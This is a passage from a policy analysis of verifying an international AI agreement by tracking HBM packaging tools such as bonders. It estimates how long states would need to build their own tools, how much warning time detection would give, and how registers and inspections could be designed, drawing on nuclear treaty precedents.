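Odds of 8 to 1 mean a probability of about 89%. But inspectors who waited for all three signs would miss most secret programmes, because few would show every one. The next table compares some rules they could use:

| Inspect companies with | Secret programmes found, out of 2 | Innocent companies inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual heater purchases | 1.6 | 30 |
| Heater purchases and recruitment | 0.96 | 1.2 |
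| All three signs | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Any two of the three | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Requiring any two signs before a visit looks like the best compromise. Inspectors would visit about six companies and have a 70% chance of catching each secret programme. Most visits would still be to innocent companies, which is tolerable if a visit is cheap and embarrasses nobody. Governments may still be reluctant to request inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

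The largest weakness in this calculation is that it assumes the two signs are independent. A display company that launches a new product may buy heaters and hire bonding engineers at the same time. If half the innocent companies with unusual heater purchases also recruited such engineers, inspectors who looked for both signs would find 15 innocent companies instead of 1.2, and the chance that a company with both signs was guilty would be 6% instead of 44%. A boom can have the same effect across an industry. According to SEMI, worldwide sales of assembly and packaging equipment rose 21% in 2025, so many companies were probably hiring and buying parts at once.

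Inspectors should look for signs that are unlikely to share an innocent explanation, such as a tip from an employee and an unregistered bonder in a memory factory. Heater orders and job advertisements could easily share one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly suggests combining news reports and social media posts with inspections when looking for hidden data centres.

Secrecy would also make each sign less likely to appear. If it halved the rate at which secret programmes show each of the three signs and left the rates for innocent companies unchanged, the chance of seeing at least two signs from a secret programme would fall from 70% to about 24%, and inspectors would still visit just as many innocent companies.

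## What does replication time mean for a treaty that tracks packaging tools?

A treaty that tracked bonders could probably delay a cheating state by a few years, but might not hold it back for longer. If China needs about three and a half years to build its own bonders and an industrial state about seven, a ban on sales would stop working while most treaties were still in force. Counting the machines could stay useful for longer if domestic toolmakers had to declare what they make and let inspectors in.

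### What verification proposals say about tools

Proposals for verifying AI agreements focus far more on chip factories than on packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six include some way of tracking chip production, three include inspections of chip factories, and only two include export controls on the equipment inside those factories. The comparison has no category for bonders or thinning tools, though the paper does list TSMC's CoWoS packaging and the three main HBM makers among the bottlenecks that make chip production easy to monitor.

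They argue that if every new AI chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. A state that had the dies and could make its own bonders might keep adding hidden accelerators, so inspectors would have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for advanced AI chips are infeasible for now, because they would be too large and complex. But they expect this to change if smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous, and say that tracking chipmaking equipment would then help.

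According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, tracking EUV scanners could probably prevent secret chip production for years, unless another way of making the chips became viable. The paper also proposes a registry of important production sites, records of how components move between companies, and factory inspections with cameras and staff interviews.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate the most chips a factory can make from its floor area and its number of lithography machines. They also suggest searching customs records for unusual imports, but note that a state could evade this by making chips locally. Making tools locally would evade it too, since customs records don't cover a bonder built and used in the same country.

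*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the closest thing to a register of bonders. In Baker's hypothetical treaty, states declare both AI chips and the machines that make them, with a location and a unique identifier for each. Inspectors look for undeclared machines and secret rooms, check what factories buy, and watch the gates for machines or parts coming in. Negotiators could extend this to bonders fairly easily. Baker also suggests monitoring the sales of companies that supply chip factories, which would work for Hanmi but not for a toolmaker that nobody knows about.

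*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict exports of AI chips and of what factories need to make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, warn that supply chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait. But none of these works seems to estimate how long a state would need to replace a particular tool, and most leave open what governments should do after detecting a violation. Both questions matter for judging whether a warning would come in time.

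### How much warning is enough?

Warning time is the time between the detection of a replication effort and its success:

W = R − D

Replication time is how long a state cut off from suppliers would take to build its own packaging tools. Tracking these tools gives other governments enough warning only if, when they detect the programme, the remaining replication time is longer than the time they need to respond.

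Suppose replication takes four years, detection takes two and a half, and a response takes one. The warning time is then a year and a half, which leaves half a year to spare.

That margin is thin, given how uncertain the numbers are. Suppose replication is equally likely to take 3, 4 or 5 years, and detection 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 years. If the two are independent, three of the nine equally likely combinations leave less than a year to respond. The response would then come too late a third of the time, even though the treaty would look safe on its central estimates.

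D should run until governments are confident enough to act, which may be long after the first clue. Baker describes an example from the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington accused Russia of a violation about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile, and testing seems to have continued for another two. The formula gives a warning time of about two years. Governments may not have been able to identify the missile as a violation until late in its testing. A secret bonder could be just as hard to identify, since it might look like an ordinary die bonder until someone used it to stack memory.

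Two years of warning wasn't enough to stop Russia from deploying the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, about six years after first raising the matter, and Russia kept its missiles. The damage was limited because Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them five years after the accusation. But the case suggests that one year is an optimistic response time when the accused state is powerful and denies the accusation.

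Decision rules can also slow a response. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council must approve short-notice inspections. Its first members are the United States and China, and it generally needs consensus to act. Taken alone, these rules would let either country block an inspection of its own factories. The other country could still use spies and satellites, but it couldn't use them to open a bonder and see who made it.

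Governments may have slightly longer than the formula suggests, because a state with working bonders would still have to make the memory, assemble the accelerators and put them to use before it gained a military or economic advantage. Wasil and colleagues count a warning as early if it comes before the violator gains any meaningful advantage in AI. If that advantage took 50,000 accelerators and the state made 100,000 a year, governments would gain at least another half a year. They would gain nothing if the state already had a stockpile of finished accelerators and was adding to it.

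### Work done before signing

The first example assumes that the state starts from nothing on the day it signs. If it has already done two of the four years' work, it will finish two years after signing. Inspectors who need two and a half years from signing to detect the programme will find it half a year after that, when the state could already have made memory for 50,000 accelerators. If the response takes another year, the total could reach 150,000.

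Allowing for a head start of H years, the condition becomes:

R − H − D > A

With the same numbers, the treaty can tolerate a head start of less than six months. This is much less than China already has.

Negotiations would also give states time to prepare. The United States signalled for nine months that it would restrict HBM before it announced the rules in December 2024, and it began enforcing them a month later. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung HBM stacks during the nine months, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month before enforcement. These 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. CXMT probably also bought enough equipment to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis that AI Frontiers cites. A treaty would probably take longer than ten months to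 negotiate, and a state that expected to cheat could use that time to buy bonders and heaters legally.

Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring every party to declare its bonders, prototypes and toolmaking projects at the start. Scher and colleagues' draft gives states 120 days to register their large groups of AI chips and move them to declared sites, and a register of bonders could have a similar deadline. Honest declarations would show how much of the replication time was left. A dishonest state might leave out its best prototype, but if the prototype turned up later, it would itself be evidence of cheating.

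### Why Iran's one-year breakout time is a poor guide

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran depended on a similar calculation. Its designers wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. This period is called breakout time. To lengthen it, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up almost all of its enriched uranium.

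One year seemed acceptable because detection would be quick. Inspectors could visit Iran's main enrichment plant daily, and instruments measured how far Iran was enriching the uranium. If Iran had started making weapons-grade material there, other governments would probably have known within days or weeks, so nearly the whole year would have been warning time. In the bonder example, replication takes four times as long but gives only six months more warning.

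Breakout time was also easier to estimate than replication time. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, so analysts could calculate breakout time from the number of centrifuges, the speed of each and the amount of uranium Iran had. Replication time depends on how soon engineers will solve problems they may not have met yet, so the estimates in the previous sections could be wrong by years.

The deal could lengthen breakout time by removing machines, but a treaty can't remove engineers' knowledge of how to build a bonder. Uranium also has a natural threshold, the amount needed for one bomb, but nobody knows how many hidden accelerators would be dangerous.

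A secret bonder programme is more like a secret enrichment plant, which the one-year figure didn't cover. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have investigated sites in four countries that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Baker finds that in three of those countries, including Iran, the inspectors learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the inspectors had special powers after the Gulf War. Inspectors looking for secret toolmakers would probably depend on tips from governments too.

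Two parts of the Iran deal are still worth copying. Inspectors monitored the workshops that made the main centrifuge parts as well as the plants that used the centrifuges. Inspectors under a bonder treaty could similarly monitor toolmakers. The deal also prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. A similar rule could automatically stop deliveries of bonders and spare parts to a state that refused an inspection. That would shorten the time needed to decide, though the cut-off might still take months to have any effect.

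### Denying tools, counting them and raising an alarm

Governments could track bonders to block sales to certain states, to estimate how much HBM a state can make from the number of machines it has, or to spot states that start building their own. The table compares how well each use would work if replication took four years or two. It again assumes two and a half years for detection, one year for a response, an output of 100,000 accelerators a year, and no stockpile.

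| Purpose | Replication takes 4 years | Replication takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Denying tools | Prevents 400,000 accelerators | Prevents 200,000 accelerators |
| Counting tools | Register could be incomplete after 4 years | Register could be incomplete after 2 years |
| Raising an alarm | Response finishes half a year early | State succeeds half a year before detection |

Each year cut from the replication time gives the state another year of production, but denying it tools still prevents production in the remaining years. A stockpile would weaken denial more, because it could keep China producing at this scale until its own bonders were ready. In that case, denial would prevent almost no production.

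With these numbers, the response to an alarm comes too late if replication takes even slightly less than three and a half years. A treaty that relied on the alarm would therefore need a good estimate of replication time, which governments are unlikely to have.

Uncertainty about how soon a state could build its own tools weakens counting the most. Outsiders can trust a register of tools only until the earliest date by which the state could have built its own, because after that it may be incomplete. For China, that date could come as soon as a year and a half after a cut-off.

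How much a few unregistered machines matter depends on what the treaty allows. Suppose a state has 100 registered bonders that each place 2 million dies a year. A secret fleet of 13 home-made machines, each placing 1 million, would add only 6.5% to its output. That is a small error if the treaty allows the state millions of accelerators, but a serious violation if it allows none.

Even a complete register would give only a rough estimate of output, because factories seem to run their bonders at only about a quarter of their rated speed. A state could make much more HBM with the same machines by running them faster. Baker suggests dealing with the same problem in chip factories by fitting the machines with instruments that measure production. On a bonder, a sealed counter that recorded each die placed would be enough, as long as nobody could tamper with it.

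### Does denial make states build their own tools sooner?

Refusing to sell bonders to a state gives its factories a strong reason to buy domestic tools and help develop them. CSET concludes that American and allied export controls have accelerated China's toolmaking efforts in this way and almost certainly increased demand for Chinese equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also lists faster growth in China's chip supply as a possible drawback of wider controls, though it says the size of the effect is unclear.

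The same reasoning has influenced American policy on finished chips. AI Frontiers reports that the Trump administration allowed China to buy Nvidia's H200 accelerators partly to weaken Huawei, on the theory that companies with access to American chips won't want inferior Chinese ones.

The usual reply is that China had decided to replace foreign tools long before it lost access to them. CSET notes that the country's efforts intensified after it published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. The United States did not impose broad controls on chipmaking equipment until 2022, and by then the second phase of China's national chip fund was already investing in toolmakers such as Naura, AMEC and Piotech. On this view, continued sales would give China more and better machines while it kept building its own.

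Hybrid bonders provide some support for the reply. The December 2024 controls didn't cover them, yet at least five Chinese groups are now developing them. This isn't a clean test, because controls on other products made hybrid bonding more attractive, and Chinese companies may have expected controls on hybrid bonding to follow. AI Frontiers, for example, called for such controls in February 2026.

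However, Chinese firms lost market share in ordinary bonding tools between 2019 and 2024, when their customers could mostly buy foreign machines. Industrial policy was in force throughout those years but didn't prevent the loss. A ban on imports would also give Chinese TC bonder makers the committed customers they lack.

Because of its industrial policy, China will probably build its own bonders eventually, and denial probably brings the date forward. If denial shortened the replication time in the first example by even one year, from five years to four, the time to spare after a response would fall from a year and a half to half a year. Denial could still be worthwhile against a state with no stockpile and few engineers, since it would prevent years of production. Against China, it would probably shorten the warning time and reduce output only slightly.

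### What should the treaty do instead?

The most useful addition would be to require domestic toolmakers to declare their bonders and admit inspectors. Each new machine would get an identifier and enter the register before it left the workshop. Inspectors could also compare the parts a company bought with the machines it built. If it bought 200 heaters and built 80 bonders with two heaters each, it would have to show inspectors the other 40 heaters or explain where they went. A company that made a few dozen machines a year wouldn't need many visits.

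Toolmakers would worry that inspectors might pass their designs to competitors. Baker points out that states accepted similar risks in nuclear treaties, and inspectors could count bonders without seeing inside the bond head. China would presumably insist that Hanmi, Besi and ASMPT accept the same inspections. The main weakness is that a state could still run a secret workshop. But the workshop would risk exposure if it used the declared toolmakers' staff, suppliers or test lines, and would probably take longer to succeed without them.

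Letting the state keep buying good foreign bonders under monitoring would give it less reason to build its own. The foreign engineers who serviced the machines might also notice a domestic one being tested nearby. The suppliers could fit production counters to the machines and stop deliveries if the state interfered with the counters.

If the treaty collapses, the state keeps the machines sold to it, and most would probably still work three years later. Suppliers could limit this risk by delivering only a few months' supply of heaters at a time, but a state that made its own heaters could ignore the limit. Monitored sales therefore make most sense where the treaty allows a state to make some accelerators, and would be hard to justify where it allows none.

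Tracking components looks less promising, because a state could stockpile even the best candidates, the fast heater and the large air-bearing spindle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a system for tracking the materials and parts used in chipmaking would take one to three years to set up, which is ample time to build up a stock of heaters. Records of heater sales could still help inspectors decide which companies to visit.

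Whatever the treaty tracks, the parties should review it before the earliest date a state might succeed in building its own tools. The low estimate for China is a year and a half, so if a response takes a year, the first review should come within six months of a cut-off. For an industrial state with a low estimate of four years, the first review could wait until the third year. AI Frontiers similarly recommends that American officials regularly audit what China can make in large quantities and adjust export controls to match.

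Reviews are useful only if the parties can act on them. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The parties could give inspectors a similar power to add tools or parts to the register. Without it, a state close to building its own tools could delay the necessary additions by prolonging the review.

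The treaty should rely more on DRAM and logic factories than on any of these measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that verification and enforcement should make violations many times harder, for example by making a banned training run take over 100 times as long. Tracking bonders can't add nearly that much difficulty, because a state can replace them within years and for a modest sum. A DRAM or logic factory is much harder to replace or hide. Inspectors there would also count wafers, and those counts would be useful even if the state had built its own bonders.

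Wafer counts have to be fairly precise, however. At CXMT's estimated yields, memory for 100,000 accelerators a year would take only about 3% of the company's capacity at the end of 2025. A factory might hide a loss of that size among its ordinary scrap. Inspectors would do better to watch the machines that etch and fill through-silicon vias, because most ordinary DRAM doesn't need them. They could also count advanced processors at the logic factories, since every hidden accelerator would need one.
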